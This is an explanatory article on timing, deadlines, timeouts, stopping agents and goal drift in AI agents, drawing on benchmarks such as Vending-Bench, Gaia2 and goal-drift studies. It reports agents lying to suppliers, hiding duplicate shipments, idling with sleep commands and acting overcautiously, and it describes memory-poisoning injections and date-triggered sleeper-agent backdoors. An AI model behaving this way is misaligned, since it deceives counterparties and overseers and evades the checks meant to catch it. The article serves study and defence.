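R appears on both sides, so analysts solve the equation by repeated substitution. For the weather task, which never waits for a lower-priority task, a first guess of 5 ms gives 5 + 2 + 12 = 19 ms. The bus task can run twice in 19 ms, which raises the total to 21 ms, and three times in 21 ms, which raises it to 23 ms. Substituting 23 ms gives 23 ms again, so the weather task always finishes within 23 ms, well within its 50 ms.

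### The Mars Pathfinder resets

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began to reset itself. Each reset cut short the day's remaining activities. The computer ran tasks like those in the table, and the weather task and the bus task sometimes needed the same lock.

If the weather task holds the lock for at most 1 ms, then B is 1 ms for the bus task, which should finish within 3 ms. With the invented numbers, this is how it could miss its deadline anyway:

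1. The weather task takes the lock. The bus task then becomes ready, needs the lock and has to wait.
2. The communications task becomes ready. It has a higher priority than the weather task, so it interrupts it and runs for 12 ms.
3. The weather task resumes, finishes its 1 ms of work and releases the lock.
4. The bus task runs for 2 ms and finishes after 15 ms, 5 ms late.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because a medium-priority task has in effect delayed a high-priority one. The three tasks together use only 54% of the processor's time, so a faster processor is not the obvious remedy. On Pathfinder, another task checked at each bus cycle whether the previous cycle's work was complete and reset the computer if it wasn't.

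Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth. They fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, a setting that lets a task holding a lock run at the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The communications task could then no longer interrupt the weather task while it held a lock that a more urgent task needed. The team had seen unexplained resets before the landing but could not reproduce them.

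A team of agents could run into the same problem. If an urgent agent needs a lock that a background agent holds, and the background agent's model call is waiting behind other customers' requests, the urgent agent has to wait for those requests too.

### Why model calls resist this analysis

A developer can limit how long a model call lasts by capping the number of tokens it may generate. If the cap is 16,000 tokens and the model produces 80 a second, a call can last up to 200 seconds, though a typical one might use 400 tokens and take five. A schedule that reserved 200 seconds for every call would leave the agent idle nearly all the time. The cap may also cut off the output before the model has chosen an action.

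Even the 200 seconds is not guaranteed, because the model usually runs on servers that many customers share, and requests can queue. No one knows in advance how many calls a task will need, either.

Developers therefore work with probabilities, and these get worse quickly over a long task. If each of 20 successive calls is on time 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

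If each call independently has a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that 200 calls all finish on time is about 13%. For a 99% chance that 20 calls all finish on time, each call would have to be on time 99.95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that delays are independent. In practice a busy server slows many calls in a row, so late calls cluster in fewer runs. More than 82% of runs may therefore have no late calls, but the remaining runs have more of them. The calculation also gives every call its own deadline, whereas users mostly care about when the whole task finishes. If the task has a limit of 200 seconds and its 20 calls normally take five seconds each, the agent has 100 seconds to spare for slow calls.

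The safest design for a hard deadline includes a fallback that runs even if the model hasn't finished. Ordinary code with a known worst-case running time can carry it out at the last safe moment. For example, the code could buy the best ticket found so far if it costs less than €80. The model can improve on that choice if it answers in time.

### Negotiating against the clock

An agent can also miss a deadline because it doesn't adjust its behaviour as time runs out. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this by having two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus and start date. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used as much time as it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. Every pair learned the total time at the start, but only some also received the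 time remaining with every message.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 12 of 300 pairs of agents (4%) reached a deal without updates on the time remaining, and 97 of 300 (32%) reached one with them. The offers were worth about the same in both groups, but agents that knew the time remaining were much more likely to accept one. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, at least 98% of pairs reached a deal, so the model was able to negotiate one.

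The agents without updates could have estimated the time, because their instructions included the speaking rate. Their messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds each, so a 240-second limit allowed roughly six. In a later experiment, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to make this kind of estimate before every action:

| Model | Total time only | Told to estimate the time left | Told the time left |
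|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Each figure is the share of 300 negotiations that ended in a deal. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time than when it was told the time. A reminder at every turn to "act with urgency", with no numbers, also worked better than the countdown. This fits Su and colleagues' result that models did better with a note that an event was over than with the date alone. A model may be told how much time is left and still not infer that it should settle.

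The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in only five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off never reached a deal with or without it. In a harder negotiation, the countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's success rate only from 0% to between 3% and 5% at the longer time limits. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message and sent only two or three messages before time ran out, so knowing the time could hardly help it. The study had no human negotiators for comparison, and all its models date from 2025.

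### Keeping to a requested time

Newer agents can usually check a clock while they work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three of them 222 tasks, mostly in coding, research and computer use, and asked them to work "for a full" period, from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside each agent's environment measured how long the agent took.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Stopped early | Ran late | Typical error |
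|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 times |

With a 2.9-fold error, a run meant to last one hour would typically last about 21 minutes or almost three hours. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times as long. Swapping the surrounding software between Fable and Astra on a smaller set of tasks left most of this difference in place, so it comes mainly from the models.

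These agents would miss fewer real deadlines than the "late" column suggests. They were told to use the whole period, which encouraged them to finish close to its end, and most of Astra's late runs were small overruns on the shortest requests. A user with a hard deadline would ask the agent to finish by a certain time and leave a margin.

An agent that finishes on time may still have used the time poorly. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. Astra and Sol also relied on time cues to estimate how long a finished run had taken. When the researchers removed those cues from the run's record, Astra's typical error grew 2.5-fold and Sol's fivefold.

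### Time-sensitive tasks in Gaia2

In Gaia2, a set of tests from Meta, agents use simulated phone apps such as email, calendars and taxi booking. One task is to message several colleagues about who should order a cab, and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks but worse at time-sensitive ones. As its reasoning setting rose from minimal to low to high, its success rate on tasks requiring long sequences of actions rose from 32% to 53% to 69%, while its score on time-sensitive tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

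To find out how much of this was due to slowness, the researchers stopped counting the time models spent generating text. GPT-5's score at its high setting then rose from 0% to 34.4% on the time-sensitive tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so delay explains only some of its failures. The software around the model may account for some of the rest, because it allowed only one tool call at a time and some tasks required several actions within a narrow window.

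The best time-sensitive score on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was 8.5%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning on. As of June 2026, the newest entry was from 30 September 2025, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Researchers also disagree about whether a test should count a model's speed. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a simulated workplace test, objects that Gaia2's method ties the score to how a provider serves the model, so the same model could score differently on a busier server. In *CoworkerBench*, the clock advances only when the agent makes a call, by an amount that doesn't depend on how fast the model ran. The agent can also choose to let time pass. This makes results repeatable and shows whether an agent plans around deadlines. But the clock advances by the same amount whether the agent takes five seconds or ten minutes to choose an action, a difference that matters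 to a user whose seat is about to be released. Gaia2's score is closer to what such a user would experience, provided the test uses the same servers.

### One step, four events

Response time alone doesn't explain every failure. In *Gaia2* a slow agent misses its window, but an agent can also act before the deadline and still do the wrong thing. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide a single step by an agent that works from screenshots into four events:

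- **Change:** something relevant changes on the screen.
- **Observation:** a new image of the screen becomes available to the agent's software.
- **Commitment:** the action becomes final.
- **Receipt:** the application receives the action.

The order of these events determines what went wrong and what would fix it.

| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Observing the screen while the model computes |
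| Stale | A newer observation is available, but the agent acts on an older one | Letting new observations alter a pending action |
| Invalidated | The action is right at commitment and wrong at receipt | Delivering the action sooner |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Responding faster |

In two test runs, an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, and both clicks arrived 400 ms after the observation. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the agent committed but was still in the latest image, so a fresher image would have helped. The categories "invalidated" and "late" overlap, since a click on a notification that disappears during delivery is both.

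Chen and Wang built a test environment, ChronotopeGym, with five tasks: clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing a code that expires, clicking a button that a banner pushes down the page, and following a trading signal that can reverse. Each task runs under three conditions. In the paused condition, the task waits for the agent. In the replay condition, the agent receives the same changing images as it would live, but an action that suited the original screen still counts. In the live condition, the action must be right when the application receives it. A drop in performance from paused to replay would mean the changing images confuse the agent, while a drop from replay to live would mean the screen had changed by the time the action arrived.

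One agent succeeded 96% of the time in replay and 29% live, although the paper doesn't name the task behind those figures. On the notification task, an agent running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in replay but never live, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond to a notification that lasted four. It also fell from 100% to 0% on the balloon and trading tasks. Its actions there arrived before the deadline, but it clicked where the balloon had been or followed a signal that had since reversed.

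The most informative experiment kept the model call and all response times the same and changed only which image supplied the click position. At balloon speeds of 4 to 16 pixels a second, using the latest image instead of the original raised the share of clicks that hit the balloon from 0% to 100%.

The researchers also tested updating the action against rerunning the model on a newer image. Each figure below is the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

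| What changes while the model computes | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Rerunning the model added up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. At 2 pixels a second, rerunning the model lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. Where keeping the original action failed, rerunning the model helped only when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. The checks described earlier for adversarial screen changes have the same weakness, because they cancel an outdated click and make the agent plan again.

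An update can change where the agent clicks or what it types, but not what it is trying to do. When the trading signal reverses, the agent has to sell instead of buy, which requires a new decision. The updates were also specific to each task, so the software was already programmed to follow the balloon or copy the new code. A general-purpose agent would have to work out which parts of its action depend on the screen, which is harder and slower.

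Speed still matters once the action is up to date. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, responded in 85.5% less time than an existing agent, Agent S3, running the same 27-billion-parameter model. Chronotope always succeeded with an eight-second deadline, while Agent S3 never did. Neither succeeded with a one-second deadline. Most of the reduction in response time came from having the model write less, since Agent S3 spent about half its time describing and checking its plans.

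Many agents add delay by waiting for a fixed time after each action so that the screen can settle. In OSWorld's official agent scripts, that pause ranges from zero to ten seconds. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, whose small vision model ends the wait as soon as the screen is ready. On 100 desktop tasks, this cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate.

### What a timeout reveals

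Software can't wait forever for an answer, so developers set a timeout, after which the software stops waiting. Suppose the ticket agent submits its €74 order and hears nothing for 30 seconds. Any of these could have happened:

- The order never reached the site.
- The site received the order but failed before charging the card.
- The site is slow and will charge the card in a few seconds.
- The site charged the card and issued the ticket, but the reply got lost.

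The agent receives the same error in all four cases. The timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. If the agent retries, it gets its ticket in the first two cases and may buy a second ticket in the others. If it gives up, it may leave the user without a ticket, or with one the user doesn't know about.

A longer timeout would help only when the site is slow, and the agent would take longer to notice real failures. Looking up the order before retrying is better, but an empty order list doesn't prove the purchase failed, because the charge may still be in progress.

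Retries can also multiply. If the model makes up to three attempts, the tool it calls makes three for each of those, and a server behind the tool does the same, a single purchase can produce 27 requests. This often happens when the site is already overloaded, and the extra requests slow it further. Developers limit this by allowing retries in only one layer and by lengthening the wait after each failure, with some random variation so that thousands of agents don't all retry at once. Each wait also uses up time before the deadline, so the software should stop retrying when a reply could no longer arrive in time.

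### Idempotency keys

Some actions are safe to repeat. Setting a spending limit to €80 twice has the same effect as setting it once, and engineers call such an operation idempotent. Paying €74 is not idempotent, but a site can make it so by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that identifies one intended purchase:

1. Before the first attempt, the software around the agent creates a key for this trip and saves it.
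2. It sends the order with the key. The site charges the card and stores the key together with the confirmation, but the reply gets lost.
3. After the timeout, the software sends the same order with the same key.
4. The site finds the key in its records and returns the stored confirmation without charging the card again.

The site has to record the key and the purchase as one atomic operation. If it charged the card first and crashed before saving the key, the retry would charge the card again. It also has to handle two requests with the same key that arrive at the same time, usually by making one wait or refusing it.

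After a timeout, a conventional program repeats the same request, but an agent's model may generate a new tool call, perhaps with slightly different wording. If the software creates a key for every tool call, the second call gets a new key and the site treats it as a new purchase. The software therefore has to create one key for each purchase the user requests and keep it even if the agent restarts or a summary replaces the conversation. The model shouldn't have to copy the key, because Zheng and colleagues found that models sometimes miscopy version numbers.

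Suppose the fare has risen to €95 and the agent reuses the key with a new order. Returning the old confirmation would be misleading, so a well-designed site rejects a known key that arrives with different details. Sites may also delete old keys, and an agent that resumes a task after that could still pay twice. A key also doesn't help if the agent gives up on the first site and books the same trip on another, because the second site has no record of the first order. The agent has to find out what happened to the first order before it books elsewhere.

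### How long it takes to stop an agent

An order to stop is also a deadline, because anything the agent does before the order takes effect may be what the person wanted to prevent. If the person types the order into the conversation, the model may not receive it until its current computation ends. The surrounding software can stop the agent faster by cancelling the computation and blocking further tool calls.

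According to OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), a central system halts model output across the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. An agent that acts every 6.5 seconds, about the average gap between actions that Xu measured on a desktop, could act five more times in that period, and a thousand such agents could act about 5,000 times. Agents that send short commands to other software could act far more often.

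The 35 seconds begin when a person or system decides to intervene. If a monitoring system took two minutes to raise an alarm and a person took five minutes to decide, the agent would have more than seven and a half minutes in total, only 8% of which would be spent halting the job. Faster detection and decisions could then shorten the total much more than a faster switch could.

OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if the system itself goes down. This handles the same uncertainty as a timeout, because a computer that loses contact with its controller can't detect whether the controller has failed or is about to send a stop command. Stopping in either case may waste work, much as Pathfinder lost the rest of a day's activities when it reset, but it keeps a model from running without control.

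Halting a model's output doesn't undo the actions the model has already started, and may not stop them. A payment request may be on its way to a bank, and a program that the agent launched on another machine may keep running. The people who stopped the agent then have to find out which of its last actions took effect, and they may have no more information than an agent has after a timeout.

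## Loss of direction over long tasks

A person can stop an agent only after noticing that something is wrong, and on a long task an agent may go off course too gradually for anyone to notice. This is called behavioural drift. In the ticket example, because of drift, the €80 limit no longer had any effect by 17:30.

### Four faults that share a name or a symptom

Clock drift shares only the name. The other three faults in the table could each lead the agent to overspend.

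| Fault | In the ticket example | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift | The machine's clock is slightly slow by evening | Elapsed time, even if the agent does nothing |
| Compounding errors | The agent misreads a timetable, and its later bookings depend on the mistake | The number of steps |
| Lost instructions | A summary of the conversation leaves out the €80 limit | The amount of text the agent reads and writes |
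| A changed goal | The limit is still in the context, but after dozens of messages about cancelled trains the agent tries to get the user home at any price | What the agent has read, including the record of its own actions |

If the agent were paused overnight, the clock would keep drifting but the other three faults would not change. An agent that takes 500 steps in an hour is therefore more exposed to behavioural drift than one that takes 20 steps in a week.

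*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates three properties that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. An agent with a short context can finish a task of thousands of steps if its software keeps summarizing earlier steps, but each summary may omit a constraint such as the €80 limit.

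Reading the agent's context at 17:30 would narrow down the cause. If the limit is missing, a reminder would probably fix the problem. If the limit is there, the agent may have made an error adding up the fares. If its sums are right and it buys a €140 ticket anyway, it is in practice pursuing a different goal.

### The compounding model

The calculation for late model calls also works for errors. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p and a single error ruins the task, its chance of getting through n steps is

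P(success) = p^n.

| Reliability per step | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% |

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing the whole task falls below one half after 69 steps, so an agent that looks reliable in a short demonstration can fail at a long job. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, none of which is true of real runs.

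Errors, like late calls, tend to cluster in certain runs. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with no errors, and the other half are hard, with 98% reliability per step. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but 57% of runs get through 100 steps and 50% get through 500. The success rate drops early, as the hard tasks fail, and then flattens.

Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten errors before they do harm, only one step in a thousand ruins the task, and the agent's chance of success over 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 61%. But an unrepaired error can make the next one more likely, and the success rate then falls faster with task length than the model predicts.

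### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a business made up of simple jobs. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to order goods by email, have a helper agent stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

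Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually triggered by a mistake about time. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The delivery was due later in the day, so the helper reported that the items weren't there.

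Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. An agent running on o3-mini started writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

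In these runs, one misunderstanding led to hundreds of further mistakes, so the errors were not independent. Results also varied sharply between runs of the same model. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a high net worth in one run and failed within a few days in the other four. This looks more like a mixture of good and bad runs than a constant risk of failure at each step, though five runs are too few to be sure.

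Some agents recovered even after a long failure. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date on an email that its goods had arrived after it first tried to stock them, and it began selling again.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Lost instructions could explain these failures, because the software showed each model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. The agent could retrieve older material only if it had written it down. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's memory filled up with the average day it stopped selling.

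| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper concludes that a growing context cannot be the only explanation. The correlation is weak support for this, because excluding one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, since an agent that uses fewer messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and fail on a later day.

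The order of events is better evidence, and it suggests that a full memory isn't what makes agents lose direction. Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling long before their memory was full, while Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. A longer context may still harm performance, since agents using GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory in a separate test.

### How agents perform now

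The best agents no longer break down in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, simulates a year and adds dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse. If each message had a 99% chance of success and agents could not recover from a failure, the chance of getting through 3,000 messages would be about one in 12 trillion. Part of the improvement may come from the new version's better tools for notes and reminders.

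In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average final balance of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All four balances are far below the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

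A low balance doesn't necessarily mean that an agent drifted. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It suspected all year that it was taking a test, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The agent was consistently too cautious. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending test, argues that final results generally reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, and also examines how performance changes over time.

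The main problem that Andon Labs reports in the September models is dishonesty. For instance, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier false figures for what its current supplier charged. It did this on day 6 of the simulated year, so the behavior did not require a long run. Run length may matter more for Grok 4.7, which wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent may keep following a policy in its notes long after the original decision has left its context.

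### Holding a goal under pressure

Vending-Bench gives an agent one goal and measures how well it does. To study whether an agent changes its goal, researchers need a second goal that conflicts with the first. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund and instructed them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. Each step represented one quarter of a year. Emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the other goal but never directly told it to switch.

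They scored drift through action as

GD = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal without pressure, and φ_e is the same share in the test. If the agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models drifted whichever goal they were assigned. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Some of this drift may be reasonable, because the emails came from the fund's own stakeholders and employees, and a human manager might have adjusted the strategy too. More forceful instructions that told the agent to ignore the other goal completely reduced drift significantly in every model.

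A temporary change of goal was harder to handle, even with the forceful wording. The agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a target, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens).

Drift through inaction meant failing to sell the high-emission shares left over from the profit phase. It was consistently greater than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones, despite instructions to sell them.

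Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history alone caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, and in most cases drift fell sharply. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random sentences, and drift rose with the number of sentences. They suggest that agents copy patterns from their own history, but caution that the evidence is weak because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift measure is also flawed in this test, because an agent that copies nonsense can't trade and so receives the maximum score even though it hasn't adopted a different goal.

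### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps of pressure, all the newer models had drift scores of zero apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

In the next test, each newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. The instructions still gave the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

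In a harder version, the models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after a 32-step temporary goal ended. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the wrong shares they had inherited. The models drifted more than after a 16-step temporary goal, so the amount of history seems to matter as well as its content.

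An agent can also keep pursuing its earlier goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its original instructions without announcing it. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. An agent could fail in the same way if its user edits its instructions partway through a task.

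Part of the inherited drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini stopped drifting when the instructions explicitly stated that the whole budget included shares it already held, but most of the other models changed little. A model's response to a direct conflict did not predict its drift. Qwen3 usually followed its original instructions when a user message openly contradicted them, but readily adopted another agent's drift.

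The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3 stayed noticeably off course after taking over from a drifted agent under pressure. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and an agent can correct the whole order in one step. The overall evidence is also narrow. The main takeover test used one GPT-4o mini run as the history, with ten repeats per model, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

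### Projections from a simulation

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports far worse results. Task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath describes these figures, which come from 847 simulated workflows, as projections. The simulation modelled the behaviour of systems built on GPT-4 and two Claude models, and its settings determined which answers were correct.

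The results therefore show what follows from the simulation's assumptions, but they can't show how often real agents drift. Rath reports statistical significance for each measure of performance, but running a simulation enough times will make any difference built into it significant. Some of the interpretation is also strained, since Rath describes one group of measures as degrading fastest and another as the most resilient when they fell by 46% and 45% respectively.

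The simulated decline speeds up as interactions accumulate. The leading agents in Vending-Bench 2 show no such pattern over thousands of messages, although that test measures business activity, not Rath's index. The index could still be useful, because companies could compute many of its twelve measures from the logs of real agents. The measures include which tools an agent calls and how often people have to correct it.

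### What might keep an agent on course

Rath projects that three remedies together would cut drift by 81.5%, but the figure comes from the same simulation. The evidence from experiments with real models is less impressive and more indirect.

Forceful wording at the start reduced drift under pressure in all of Arike and colleagues' models. Neither goal-drift study compared runs with and without later repetition of the goal. In Vending-Bench, the software prompted a model to continue its mission whenever it stopped using its tools. o3-mini received hundreds of these messages without recovering, but they didn't mention what was wrong. Sehgal and colleagues' negotiators did better when reminded at every turn to act with urgency. Restating the goal should help most when the original has dropped out of the context. It should help less when the agent can already name the right goal but keeps shares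 that don't fit it, as many of Menon and colleagues' models did.

Checkpoints, points at which software saves and tests the work, can greatly reduce the number of steps lost to compounding errors. An agent with 99% reliability per step that must restart a 500-step task after each failed attempt needs about 76,000 steps on average to succeed. With a checkpoint after every 50 steps, it repeats only the part that failed and needs about 830 steps on average. Both figures assume that the agent finishes each attempt before the software tests it.

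This calculation also assumes that the test finds every error and that the agent can undo its work, but an agent can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The test should not consist of the model reviewing itself, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information. A checkpoint can also preserve drift, because any model that resumes from a history saved after the agent went off course is in the same position as the models that took over from GPT-4o mini.

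Starting again with a fresh context removes the history that an agent might copy. The takeover experiments suggest that this matters, because replacing the model while keeping the history often failed. But they didn't test a fresh context directly, which would require giving the same model the same half-finished portfolio with and without its history. A fresh context also can't change what the agent has already bought. The agent still needs a summary or notes to continue, and these can omit the €80 limit, repeat a bad policy like Grok's or contain something an attacker planted.

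An outside monitor can check what an agent reports or what it does. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal at the end of a run, the answers largely matched their drift scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. But asking for the goal would have missed the later models that named the right goal and kept the wrong shares, which a monitor could have caught by examining the portfolio.

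Low activity is easy to measure and can be a sign that an agent has lost direction, since o3-mini's net worth stagnated during periods when it hardly used its tools. Measuring activity would not have flagged Haiku, which kept sending threats. For the train ticket, ordinary code could compare each purchase with an €80 limit stored outside the agent's context. This would catch the overspending whether the agent had lost the limit, added up the fares wrongly or changed its goal, but it would not stop the agent from buying a €60 ticket to the wrong city.

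## Whether time-based attacks need their own category in threat models

Most of the timing failures described so far can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause many of them on purpose. Security teams use threat models to decide which attacks to test for, and they can easily overlook an attack that fits none of the model's categories. Adding a category for time-based attacks might prevent this, but that depends on how much these attacks have in common, and the term covers three quite different things.

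### Target, means and concealment

Time can be the target of an attack, the means of carrying it out, or a way to conceal it.

| Role of time | What the attacker does | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Makes a clock wrong | The agent's machine is a day slow, so the agent books the wrong date |
| Means | Changes or delays something at a chosen moment | The seller raises the fare while the model is computing |
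| Concealment | Plants something harmful that stays inactive until later | A false rule in the agent's notes affects a booking weeks afterwards |

A well-timed fare change works even if every clock is right. An attack that waits may not need a clock either, because it can wait for an event such as the user's next request. The roles can also combine. Someone may set a clock back to make the logs misleading, and a false date could activate hidden behaviour that depends on the date.

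### Attacks that wait

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can try to plant a false one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A customer-support agent reads a refund request with an instruction hidden in the attachment and saves the instruction to memory as a fact. Six weeks later, in another session, the agent retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund. The logs show a routine request in the first session and a routine refund in the second, so neither log contains evidence of the whole attack.

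Experiments confirm that such notes can be planted. Chu cites one, MINJA, in which researchers used ordinary queries to insert false records into agents' memories, with a success rate of 98.2%. That figure covers only the planting, and a later session still has to retrieve the record and act on it before any harm occurs.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone secretly trains into a model to appear only under a certain condition, called the trigger. It sits in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so an auditor won't find it written down anywhere. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, in one case a particular year given as the current date. Chu recounts that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A later detector identified backdoored models with 92.5% accuracy, but only on known kinds of backdoor.

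One weakness of date triggers is that a tester can list the possible dates. Covering the next ten years would take about 3,650 runs of each test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have already run the same questions for every date of 2024, though for a different purpose. Testing every date would miss a trigger that combined a date with a particular customer or phrase, and the number of possible combinations is unlimited.

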